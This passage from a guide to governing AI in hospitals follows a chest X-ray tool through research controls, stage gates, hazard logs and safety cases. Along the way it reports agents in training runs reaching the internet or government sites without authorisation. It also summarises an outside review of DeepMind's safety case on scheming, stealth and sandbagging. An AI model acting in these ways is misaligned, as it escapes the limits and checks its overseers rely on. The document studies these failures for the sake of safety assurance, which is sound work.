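In the second OpenAI case, on 20 September, an agent in a training run contacted a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no live internet access. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company had assumed in its safety case for the run, a structured argument that the work was safe, that the model could not get online. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI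 pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to have to pause again as other problems emerge.

These cases arose in very different circumstances from a hospital's. The three incidents in Anthropic's first review involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and the models had been instructed to attack something. An X-ray tool that can only flag images could not do anything similar. But the organisational mistakes did not depend on a powerful model. A research team might believe that the IT department had disconnected a test server from the live booking system, while the IT department believed that the team wanted the connection. If the experiment involved an agent that rearranges appointments, real patients could lose theirs.

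### Controls that fit the experiment

It follows that the hospital should set research controls according to what an experiment can reach, however far the project is from release.

| What the experiment can reach | Example | Who approves it | Connections | Checks while it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data only | Training the X-ray tool on old images without names | Research lead and data protection staff | None to live systems or the internet | Monthly, by the owner |
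| Live data, with the output hidden from anyone treating patients | Running the tool silently beside radiologists for a month | The same people and the clinical safety officer | Read-only | Weekly, by the owner |
| People or working systems | Showing flags to radiologists in a trial, or letting an agent book appointments | The same people and a research ethics committee | Only those on an approved list | Continuous, with someone on duty who can stop it |

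The X-ray tool is in the high risk tier because of what it could do on the wards, but its early research belongs in the first row. A crude scheduling agent could start in the third row.

One page is enough for the first row, purpose and data. It should state the research question, the source of the data, who may see the data and any use that the approval does not cover. A new purpose needs a new page. For example, permission to use images for a study may not extend to building a product from them.

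In the UK, a research ethics committee does not generally have to review a study that uses only information from past care, provided the researchers cannot identify the patients. Most of the research on the X-ray tool could therefore go ahead without a review. A committee's main job is to protect the people in a study, so its approval is weak evidence that the finished tool will work for patients whose images were left out, and the hospital needs to check this itself.

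**Access and connectivity.** Someone should test network isolation before each experiment rather than rely on a form to confirm it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify it before every evaluation. Isolation is not always possible. In a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and it took unauthorised actions. If an experiment needs a live connection, someone has to monitor it in real time.

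When two organisations run an experiment together, each can assume that the other has checked the experiment's limits. Their agreement should name one person to confirm each limit.

**Publication.** Someone outside the team should read each paper before submission and inspect any model the team plans to share, because a trained model can sometimes reveal details of the records it learned from. The reader should also check that the paper reports excluded patients and failures. A limit of ten working days would stop the check from being used to bury bad results. AI developers also have to decide what to disclose about incidents. Anthropic decided to release one lightly redacted transcript and withhold the others to protect the organisations affected. At OpenAI, any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and an internal Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, according to 日本時事新聞.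 A hospital could give junior researchers the same right, since they often know about failures that never reach a journal.

Before an experiment starts, the team should write down the conditions that would end it, because after six months' work the team will find reasons to continue. The Ministry of Defence requires its staff to halt development, as well as use, if severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its highest risk level, even if the company does not plan to release it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the framework had committed OpenAI to a pause at that level, and that the company had judged that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached it.

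The conditions for stopping the X-ray study could include identifiable images turning up outside the approved storage, a doctor using the output to treat a patient outside the study's rules, or anyone finding a connection missing from the list. Someone other than the owner should decide whether to restart. Anthropic required teams to have each repaired training exercise recertified before reusing it. OpenAI went further in September and abandoned training of the model involved, IANS reported.

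The hospital also has to decide how quickly an experiment must stop. In OpenAI's September case, the monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the run continued for more than two hours after that. The company can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, 日本時事新聞 reports. That is a real improvement if the delay was technical, but it would not have helped much if people spent the two hours deciding whether to give the order. The hospital should therefore let whoever is on duty stop an experiment first and investigate afterwards, since a stored-data study loses very little if it is interrupted for an afternoon.

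### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. The emphasis changes as it moves:

| Stage | Who uses the model | What the company mainly relies on |
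|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | The model's own behaviour, automated filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | The model's own behaviour, automated filters and investigation of misuse |

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls in the first stage. The models have not finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than any customer would, in one case with 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. During training, models also take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually.

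OpenAI calls staff use of a model a major change in risk, since the model can now reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Many organisations would treat such use as harmless because the public is not involved. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's own experience, in which limited staff use of one model exposed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, and the company then suspended access. Staff use was a useful test only because it was limited and someone was prepared to end it.

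The company conducts these reviews itself, although a board committee oversees them, and they are too new to have much of a record. OpenAI has also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. The hospital can apply the same principle with a simpler process by requiring separate permission for research, a trial among its own staff and routine use.

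### The gate for the X-ray tool

A *stage gate* is a decision point where a team must show specified evidence before its project can move on. The X-ray tool's first gate comes when the research team wants to pass it to the hospital's software developers. The one-page handover document lists the tool's limits, and at the gate somebody examines the evidence behind that list.

| Evidence | What the research team hands over | A good reason to refuse it |
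|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Which hospitals and scanners the images came from, in which years, with what permission, and who decided which ones showed cancer | Nobody can trace the images, or the permission covers research only |
| Excluded patients | How many images the team left out and why, including all those from portable machines | The team gives a reason but no numbers |
| Known failures | Every cancer that the tool missed in testing, with any pattern, such as tumours behind the heart | There is only an overall score |
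| Untested settings | Scanners, patient groups and working conditions that the team never tried | The list is blank |
| Test method | The threshold, and proof that no patient's images were used for both training and testing | The team chose the threshold after seeing the final results |

Most of these have a counterpart in JSP 936. The Ministry of Defence requires a record of where data came from, starting at collection, and wants any model for real-world use to come with its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. A team that has shown that a system works in one environment must analyse how the final environment differs.

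The head of the development team and the clinical safety officer should each be able to reject the evidence without the other's agreement. The head of development has good reason to look closely, because they will inherit any problem, but they also have a delivery date to meet, which the clinical safety officer does not. The research lead presents the evidence and answers questions but has no vote, and can appeal to the medical director.

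The portable machines show why the gate is worthwhile. Suppose they produce 15,000 of the hospital's 100,000 chest X-rays a year, and 150 of those show cancer. The research team measured the tool's 90% detection rate on images from fixed scanners. If the tool caught only 60% of the cancers on portable images, it would miss 60 of them instead of 15, and its overall detection rate would be 85.5%. The share of cancers missed would exceed the quarterly check's 14% trigger in only slightly more than half of quarters, so the hospital might run the tool for six months before anyone suspected a problem. The second row of the table could have revealed it on the first day.

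Refusing the tool outright would be excessive, because the developers can do useful work while someone fills this gap. A *conditional pass* lets them start, on written terms:

- Within eight weeks, the research lead must run the tool on last year's portable images, which include 150 confirmed cancers, and it must flag at least 128 of them.
- The research lead must also report the false alarms on those images.
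- Until the clinical safety officer accepts the results, the software must reject portable images with a clear message. If it merely left them unflagged, a radiologist could take that as reassurance.
- No one treating a patient may see the tool's output.
- If the eight weeks pass without a result, the pass lapses and development stops.

The figure of 128 is a compromise. A tool that catches 90% of these cancers would fail by chance about 3% of the time, while one that catches only 80% would pass about 6% of the time. With 30 cancers instead of 150, the test would be much worse at telling the two apart, and the officer would have to ask other hospitals for images.

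OpenAI did something comparable in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller runs and gathered more evidence about the model's behaviour. A mistake would matter less at that smaller scale.

Some gaps should lead to a refusal. One is having no permission to build a product from the images, because every month of development adds to the work the hospital may have to throw away. Another is not knowing how the researchers decided which images showed cancer, because all the test results depend on those decisions. The hospital should also count its conditional passes. If nearly every project gets one, research teams have learned that they can leave the difficult evidence until later.

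### Pilots that become services

A project can also bypass the gate without anyone intending it. Suppose four radiologists agree to try the X-ray tool for 12 weeks. It helps, so nobody switches it off. A colleague asks for a login, and then the night shift does. Fourteen radiologists are using it by week 30, the department has arranged its rota around it, and the research fellow who understood it has left. The department is now running the tool as a service, although it was approved only as an experiment.

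The signs are easy to measure. The research lead should report the number of users and images each week against the numbers in the approval, and logins should expire on the end date unless someone signs an extension. Complaints when the tool goes down are another useful sign, because people do not normally depend on an experiment. If the department wants to keep the tool, it may well get approval, but it should go through the gate first. Until then, the tool should be off or back within its original limits. The hospital should warn the radiologists of this at the start, because otherwise the clinical safety officer will appear to be taking away something that works.

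Documents written after the event are harder to spot because they often look better than genuine records, which are untidy and include abandoned ideas, changes of mind and unexplained failures. A team that writes everything up in the week before the gate tends to remember the choices that worked. Its file may then contain a dozen documents created within three days of each other. The team may also give a scientific-sounding reason for excluding portable images when it actually left them out because they were stored on a different server.

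An assessor can pick three statements from the file and ask for records the team made at the time, such as an email, a dated lab notebook entry or the saved version of the code. Anthropic could establish in July what its models had done in April because it had kept the original transcripts, and it could search them again after its first review missed a case. A summary written in April would have left out what the models did, because nobody had noticed it yet.

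Sometimes reconstruction is the only option, particularly for projects that began before the hospital had these rules. The team should then label the document as a reconstruction, give the date it was actually written and name the people whose memories it relies on. The clinical safety officer can accept a reconstruction for minor points. For the origin of the data or the list of excluded patients, the officer should ask the team to go back to the images and count again.

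## Building and testing a system: hazards, evidence and the safety case

The X-ray tool enters development with a conditional pass and a written list of its limits. The developers must turn a research model into software that radiologists can use, and show that it is safe enough to switch on. They look for the ways it could hurt somebody, deal with each one, and write down why they think the remaining risk is acceptable.

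### Intended use and hazards

The first document states what the tool is for. "Detects lung cancer" is too loose, because it would cover a child's X-ray or an image that no radiologist ever opens. A better statement is that the tool flags chest X-rays of adults, taken on fixed scanners, for suspected lung cancer, and that a radiologist reads every image whether or not the tool flags it. The document should also exclude some uses, including analysing images from portable machines and deciding that an image can go unread. Somebody will eventually propose saving time by not reading the 89,200 images a year that the tool doesn't flag.

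The team then looks for hazards. Developers can think of some themselves, such as a server failure, but they rarely see how people work at the end of a long shift. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* therefore includes hazard workshops among the activities that a clinical safety officer may run or oversee. Similarly, the Professional Record Standards Body's *Core Information Standard*, which covers shared care records, describes a plan to collect hazards from a workshop and from the wider consultation.

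For the X-ray tool, the workshop needs at least a developer, a radiographer, someone from IT and two radiologists, one of whom works nights. They follow an image from the scanner to the finished report and ask at each step what would happen if the tool were wrong, late, switched off or misunderstood. Suppose the night radiologist says they would read the flagged images first and skim the rest when the list is long. That could be the tool's most serious hazard, and nobody in the development team had thought of it.

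### The cancer that the tool does not flag

The team now has to estimate how much harm this could do. It makes four assumptions:

- Each of the year's 1,000 cancers appears on one X-ray.
- Radiologists working alone find 85% of cancers, including 85% of those that the tool would miss.
- They find 95% of the cancers that the tool flags, because they look harder at those images.
- They find only 70% of the cancers that it does not flag, because they trust it.

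| | Cancers | Found without the tool | Found with the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the image | 900 | 765 | 855 | +90 |
| Tool does not flag it | 100 | 85 | 70 | −15 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **850** | **925** | **+75** |

The second assumption is probably too simple, because people also find a tumour behind the heart hard to see. The hospital will have to replace all four assumptions with measurements.

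A net gain of 75 detected cancers is a strong reason to use the tool but a poor measure of safety. If radiologists stopped opening unflagged images, they would lose 85 detections and still gain 90, so the hospital could report a net gain of five even though nobody looked at nine-tenths of its X-rays.

The net figure also depends on how many cancers the tool catches. In the earlier example, it caught only 60% of the 150 cancers on portable images. At that rate, readers would find nine more of the 90 flagged cancers and nine fewer of the 60 unflagged ones. The hospital would find no more cancers overall, and some of its sickest patients would be worse off. This is a good reason for the software to reject those images.

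The 15 are also different people from the 90, and a radiologist working without the tool would have found the cancers in the 15. The hazard needs a control because the hospital can probably keep most of the gain and avoid most of the loss. If it could have the 90 only by accepting the 15, some would argue that it should take the course that finds the most cancers, and that argument would be hard to answer.

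To decide how urgent the control is, the team rates severity and likelihood. The hospital could use a grid like this one, with ratings that match its levels of approval:

| Worst likely harm | Less than once in ten years | Up to once a year | 2 to 11 times a year | 12 or more times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or lasting serious harm | Moderate | Major | Major | Critical |
| Temporary harm that needs treatment | Minor | Moderate | Moderate | Major |
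| Inconvenience | Minor | Minor | Minor | Moderate |

Fifteen missed cancers a year put the hazard in the top right-hand cell. A hospital a tenth the size would expect one or two a year and might rate the hazard as major, although each of its patients would face the same danger. The log should therefore include the rate, here 15 per 1,000 cancers, as well as the yearly count.

### Choosing a control and testing it

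The cheapest control is an on-screen warning that the tool can miss cancers. However, only one unflagged image in 892 shows a cancer, so a radiologist would almost always see the warning when there was nothing to find, and people soon stop reading a message like that. Training has a similar weakness because it relies on a tired person remembering it.

A design change depends less on memory. The software could hide the tool's output until the radiologist has recorded their own finding. The radiologist would then look again at any flagged image they had thought was clear. If every flagged image needed another 30 seconds, the 10,800 flags would add 90 hours of work a year. The hospital would also have to stop using the flags to put urgent images at the top of the list, because the order would reveal which images had been flagged.

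The control creates a new hazard. A radiologist in a hurry could click "nothing found" just to see the tool's result. The team should add this to the log, and the software should record how long each first reading takes.

Building the control might take a month. Releasing the tool without it for that month would find about six extra cancers (75 ÷ 12), but one or two patients would miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have had (15 ÷ 12). On those numbers alone, the hospital should release the tool at once, but a temporary gap often becomes permanent. A reasonable compromise would be to release it now, ask radiologists to write down their finding before they open the tool's output, and set a fixed date for the software change. Nobody could enforce that request, so the rating would stay critical and only the chief executive could approve the release.

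Testing the tool by itself would not show whether this control works, because the harm comes from how people use the output. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) describes a Danish trial of software that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software recognised cardiac arrests better than the call handlers did, but handlers who had its help did not improve significantly. The trial did not investigate why. Sujan and colleagues suggest that too many false alarms may have reduced the handlers' confidence in the software, or that the handlers were already too good to improve much. Two members of the team worked for the company that makes the software, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a disappointing result.

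The hospital should therefore test radiologists and software together. It can take last year's stored images of the 100 cancers that the tool failed to flag, mix them with several hundred clear images, and give them to radiologists who have not seen them. Before the test, the team sets a pass mark of 78 cancers found. If radiologists using the new design find 85% of such cancers on average, they will fall short by chance about 2% of the time. If they still find only 70% on average, they will pass by chance about 5% of the time. A second group should read the same images without the tool, to check the assumed 85%.

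The study also needs some cancers that the tool does flag, because a radiologist who has just recorded "nothing found" may be reluctant to change their mind, which would reduce the gain of 90.

If the radiologists find 83 of the 100, the expected loss falls from 15 patients a year to two, though with a sample this small it could be anything from none to about 11. The result probably also overstates their usual performance, because people tend to look harder when they know they are being tested and cancers are far more common than usual.

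NHS England's *Clinical Safety* asks for a log that follows each hazard from its discovery through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with dates or version numbers so that a reader can trace the changes. The entry for this hazard might look like this:

| | Before the control | After the control |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A radiologist overlooks a cancer on an image that the tool did not flag | The same |
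| Cause | The radiologist takes the missing flag as reassurance | The same, or the radiologist clicks through to see the output |
| Control | Yearly training | Output hidden until the radiologist records a finding, plus the training |
| Evidence | None that training changes how people read | 83 of 100 found, against a pass mark of 78 |
| Severity | Death or lasting serious harm | The same |
| Likelihood | About 15 a year | About 2 a year, possibly up to 11 |
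| Rating | Critical | Major |
| Owner | Lead developer | Lead radiographer, from the day of release |
| Status | Open; blocks release | Medical director to accept or refuse |

Adding a warning does not change the severity, because a missed cancer is as dangerous as before. If a team lowers the severity score after adding one, the clinical safety officer should ask the team to justify the change.

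### The argument in a safety case

In the safety case, the team uses its evidence to argue that the tool is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulators first formally used safety cases for nuclear sites in 1965. Sujan and colleagues compare a safety case to the discussion section of a research paper, where the writers explain what their findings mean and how far to trust them.

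The top claim for the X-ray tool would be that this version, at this threshold, is acceptably safe for flagging suspected lung cancer on adults' X-rays from the hospital's fixed scanners, if a radiologist reads every image. Smaller claims support it. These are four of them:

| Claim | Evidence | Why it supports the claim | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool flags about 90% of cancers | Results on a year of images that played no part in training | They come from the same scanners and the same kinds of patient | The hospital will replace a scanner next year |
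| Radiologists still find most unflagged cancers | 83 of 100 found in the test | They used the finished software | They knew that it was a test |
| The software rejects portable images | It rejected all 500 in a test | It reads the type of machine from the image file | Somebody may label a file wrongly |
| Radiologists use the version that the team tested | A check of the version number at installation | The software will not start if the numbers differ | One engineer maintains the check |

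The third column is easy to leave out, but without it a reader has to guess why the evidence matters. The fourth lists *defeaters*, the safety engineers' term for doubts that could overturn the claim. For example, 500 rejections out of 500 don't rule out failures. As a rule of thumb, when no test fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of tests. That is 0.6% here, or 90 of the 15,000 portable images a year. The team can run more tests, find another way to block those images, or explain why it accepts the doubt.

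Showing that the team met every clause of a standard is different from arguing that the system is safe. PRSB's work on its care-record standard includes a compliance table for DCB0129. Each row lists a requirement, such as a hazard log, with a "Y" and the section where it appears. A table like this is quick to check and shows which documents are missing. But the X-ray team could get a "Y" for its hazard log even if the log contained only the useless warning. The hospital needs both the safety argument and the table, with the table as an appendix.

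The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them already know the conclusion they want. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, accept that a badly made case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the team has built. They blame the habit of writing the case at the end. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the evidence.

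Their remedy is to start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. That would help the X-ray team, because hiding the flag takes little work in the first month and much more after release. It would not remove the writers' bias, so the hospital should also ask a radiologist from outside the project to write one page arguing that the tool is unsafe.

The clinical safety officer then decides whether the evidence supports the claims. Because the remaining risk is rated major, the medical director decides whether to accept it. The lead radiographer confirms that the department can work within the stated limits. Their signatures cover one version of the system in one setting, and approval from a national body does not replace them. NHS Digital's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* concerns a guide for connecting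 decision-support software. The national safety group endorsed how the programme had managed clinical risk, but responsibility stayed with the manufacturer and the deploying organisation.

### Model cards and system cards

Two shorter documents, the model card and the system card, often accompany or replace a safety case. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* explains how the Ministry of Defence's handbook for AI practitioners distinguishes them. A *model card* describes one model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. A *system card* describes the whole system in which the model runs, its environment and the risks that arise there.

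The X-ray tool's model card would give the 90% detection rate, the 10% false alarm rate, the threshold and the kinds of image in the training data. The loss of 15 patients would appear only on the system card, because it comes from radiologists' trust in the tool. The system card would also include the hidden output and the block on portable images. Both cards let a reader find the main facts in a few minutes and help another team decide whether to reuse the model. Neither card has to contain an argument that the system is safe.

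AI developers use the terms "system card" and "model card" loosely. xAI calls its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) a model card in the introduction. The contents of these documents vary even more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic spent 29 pages on whether one model behaved as intended, while another developer published a 22-page technical report with nothing on safety evaluations.

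A developer can also publish a model card late. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that lawmakers wrote a letter complaining about the delay in publishing a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about a "minimal" model card that lacked substantive detail on outside testing. DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its public commitments. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, the company now publishes full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards. A hospital that plans to build on one of these models should ask for the full report.

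### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

DeepMind had also published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that Google has since replaced. It concerned *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need a basic awareness of its own situation and as much skill at avoiding detection as the most skilled people have. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities, so DeepMind concluded that it could not cause such harm.

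*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people from outside the company examined this argument, each working about a day a week for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. Each reviewer first read the case alone to avoid being influenced by the others. The team then checked what the case covered, developed its own scenarios in which the model could cause severe harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-arguments. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the developer's bias in the other direction.

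The reviewers found problems before they reached the test results. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to choose their own threshold, such as losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They could not tell whether the safety case covered only the model or also the tools and memory that people might attach to it. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment to DeepMind's staff or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether anyone had used the case to decide on a release or it was a piece of research.

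The first step of the argument was also weak. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, somebody with access to an important system made a mistake and the ordinary checks failed. Nobody had to hide anything for this to happen, and an AI system with similar access could cause harm in the same way.

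The tests gave only moderate support even to narrow claims about what the model did in them. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file. Only two of the five tests of stealth gave meaningful support. The reviewers also saw no evidence to rule out *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly in a test. They concluded that the results were weak evidence that the model lacked these abilities in real use.

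Their broader argument is that better tests would still not be enough. For systems that could cause severe harm, safety engineers typically want a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the rule of thumb that applied to the portable images, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure to show this, all of them representative of real use. Nobody can do that. The reviewers therefore want evidence about how the organisation built the system and how it will look after it. They name four things that a test score leaves open, and each has a parallel in the hospital:

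| What the tests leave open | The concern about a frontier model | The same gap for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the system | Developers keep updating the model, so old results may not apply | Somebody adjusts the threshold after the test |
| The test itself | A model in use inside the company could tamper with the code that tests it | Test images find their way into the training data |
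| Who can say no | Commercial pressure could weaken oversight | The project lead overrules the safety officer |
| Culture and skill | Staff use weak comparisons and arbitrary pass marks as evidence | Nobody on the team understands sample sizes |

The argument is convincing for a system that could cause a disaster. OpenAI's September incident supports it, because no test of the model's abilities would have exposed the company's mistake about internet access. The argument is weaker for the X-ray tool, because the hospital confirms 1,000 cancers a year and can measure a miss rate of 10% directly. Even there, the results apply only to the version and threshold that the team tested.

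Evidence about an organisation also has limits. A careful team can still build a poor tool, and the research on hospital accreditation was inconclusive. Barrett and colleagues rely mostly on existing practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, and do not compare AI developers that have this kind of assurance with those that lack it. Several of them also specialise in safety assurance, the work they think developers should do more of. Organisational evidence is best read as a supplement to testing. The reviewers treat the gaps as typical of the whole field, and praise DeepMind for publishing its argument and its tests.

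DeepMind had admitted many of the doubts in the original case. It described some thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary" and noted that economic pressure might lead a company to supervise AI less closely than it supervises people. It still expected the case to hold in the near future. In the September 2025 version of its safety framework, DeepMind described its approach to this kind of risk as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. This suggests that the reviewers may have judged a research exercise by the standard of a release decision, although they were open about doing so.

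Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the review, sets out the company's current position. The company writes a safety case only when a model reaches a "critical capability level", the point at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. It treats a model that reaches none of these levels as an acceptable risk. An internal governance body must approve the remaining risk before an external release or a high-risk internal one, and it reviews important changes to the safety case afterwards. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis.

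DeepMind therefore agrees that release needs more than a test score, but disagrees with reviewers about how much of the other evidence outsiders should see. The framework says that the company has a comprehensive governance structure with clear responsibilities, but covers it in a single paragraph. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls that section thin and objects to the reliance on internal judgement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) partly meets the reviewers' requests, with sections on the scope and key assumptions of its loss-of-control assessment, and on whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests.

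### General-purpose models and agents

The X-ray tool does one thing, but the model behind the hospital's discharge-letter assistant can also translate a leaflet, suggest a diagnosis or write a poem. No workshop could cover everything staff might ask of it.

Developers deal with this by grading what a model can do. Google DeepMind works backwards from the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, such as help with a cyberattack, and sets each critical level at the minimum abilities a model would need. This covers many uses that nobody has thought of. But it is of limited help to a hospital, because a model could pass every assessment and still invent an allergy or put a wrong dose in one letter, errors far below the scale of harm that these levels address.

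Another approach is to study a sample of pathways to harm in detail. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's first attempt at such a case, the company took six months, gathered information from hundreds of people and wrote 60 pages on nine representative pathways. The detail makes the argument easier to challenge, but the most important pathway may not be among the nine.

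The hospital has an advantage over the developer because it can restrict the setting enough to list the uses. It could give the letter assistant one patient's record at a time and one template, and block sending until a doctor signs. The team can then hold an ordinary hazard workshop about letters. Likely hazards include invented or omitted facts and details from another patient. The team can use the developer's safety report as evidence for some claims about the model and record whatever the report leaves out in the column of known doubts.

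It is harder to make a safety case for an open chat tool. The hospital can assess the uses it permits, but staff will sometimes go beyond them. The team should record this in the safety case and test a few likely forbidden requests to see how the tool responds.

For an agent, the team can list actions instead of uses. A booking agent, for example, might be able to read referrals, offer appointments, cancel appointments and message patients. For each action, the team asks what would happen if the agent did it wrongly, at the wrong time, too often or not at all. That gives 16 questions, which the team can work through in an afternoon. The Knight Capital loss shows why "too often" is on the list. A clerk who misunderstands a rule might cancel three clinics before somebody notices, but an agent could cancel every clinic in the hospital overnight. A good design control would stop the agent after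 20 cancellations until a clerk has checked them.

The team should test the agent with the same tools, memory and permissions that it will have in use, because a model that behaves well by itself may behave differently once it can act. The safety case also needs to state which changes would make it invalid, including a new permission or a new version of the model. For the letter assistant, the team could keep 200 difficult test records and rerun them before accepting any update. Even if none of the resulting letters contained a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so the doctor who signs the letters would still have to read them.

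### Signs of paper safety

A hazard log copied from a template is the easiest problem to find. The X-ray tool's log might warn about wrong drug doses, or have another hospital's name in a footer. A log written by a language model is harder to notice, because the text will fit the product and sound sensible. The clinical safety officer can ask which hazards came from somebody on this project and what the team changed as a result. If nobody on the project identified a hazard and the team changed nothing, the hazard workshop probably never took place. A safety case that lists no known doubts should also raise suspicion, since every real project has some.

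Some hazards have no owner, or belong to "the project team", which will disband after the release. This often happens when the developers choose a control that they can't carry out, such as training for radiologists that nobody in radiology has agreed to provide. The officer should phone a few of the owners on the list to check that they know about their hazard and ask what they are doing to control it.

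Tests chosen after the results are known are harder to spot because the numbers are genuine. Suppose the hidden output makes no difference and radiologists still find only 70% of the unflagged cancers. One study would pass this useless control about 5% of the time. If the team ran five studies with different radiologists and reported only the best, the chance of a pass would rise to 23%. The team might sincerely believe that something else had gone wrong in the other four.

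Before anyone sees a result, the officer should save a dated copy of the test plan, including the pass mark, the choice of images and the number of attempts. The team can still change the plan for a good reason, such as a fault in the display, but it must also report the abandoned runs. An officer who joins the project late can compare the date of the pass mark with the date of the first results file. If the pass mark is dated later and the tool found only one more cancer than it needed to pass, the team should repeat the test on new images.

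## Putting a system into use and monitoring it

The medical director has accepted the X-ray tool's remaining risk, and the software is ready to install. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from the people who built it. The radiology department still has to find out how the tool behaves in everyday work, introduce it in steps small enough to reverse, and notice if it gets worse.

### Why each hospital needs its own assessment

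Suppose a smaller hospital nearby wants to use the tool, and regulators allow it. The hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, and 100 of them show cancer. The safety case it receives covers another hospital's patients and scanners, and assumes that a radiologist reads every image. At the smaller hospital, a junior doctor may be the only person who looks at an X-ray before morning. The claim that the tool is acceptably safe might therefore not hold there, even though the software is identical.

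Patients differ from place to place. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, a randomised trial covering 93,326 chest X-rays requested by GPs at five NHS trusts. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 people. The rate was 0.38% of patients at University College London Hospital and 0.7% in Leicester and Nottingham. The London hospital has an established screening programme, which may find some cancers before anyone requests an X-ray, but the trial could not test this.

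Equipment and settings also affect how well a system works. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. It detected 54% of cancers, including those that came to light over the next 39 months, compared with 44% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that the software's threshold needed adjusting. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* points out that most studies have tested one algorithm at one site, on one manufacturer's machine.

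The way staff work can even reverse a tool's effect. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, with AI, the rate of recalling women for more tests was 21% lower in an American practice and 13% higher in a Spanish programme. The reviewers think this difference depends on where each programme set its threshold and how it settled disagreements, rather than on the algorithm.

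Many hospitals skip this local work. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2024 survey of 2,174 American hospitals. Among those using predictive models, 66% had checked most or all of their models for accuracy on their own patients, 53% had checked for bias, and 53% monitored the models after introduction. A third did none of these for most of their models. The hospitals reported on themselves, and only about half of those invited took part, so the true figures could well be worse.

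The smaller hospital could accept the test showing that the software rejects portable images without repeating it, provided its own machines label their files in the same way. It should repeat the accuracy test on its own past images, choose its own threshold and hold its own hazard workshop. Webb (2026), in *Shaping Safer AI Adoption*, separates an organisation's readiness to decide on a tool from its readiness to use it safely. The smaller hospital might sensibly decide to buy the tool and still have nobody to monitor it.

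### What to ask of a supplier

The hospital bought most of its 120 systems, so it has to get the makers' evidence for those through contracts. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Setting up an ‘implementation and governance framework’ for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes one NHS trust's approach. The trust asked suppliers for the approved statement of intended use, evidence that the product addressed a problem the trust had, and the training data. It then tested the software on past images from its own patients and machines. When the software missed something that a radiologist had found, the trust asked the supplier to explain the miss and make changes. The account comes from one radiologist and gives no results.

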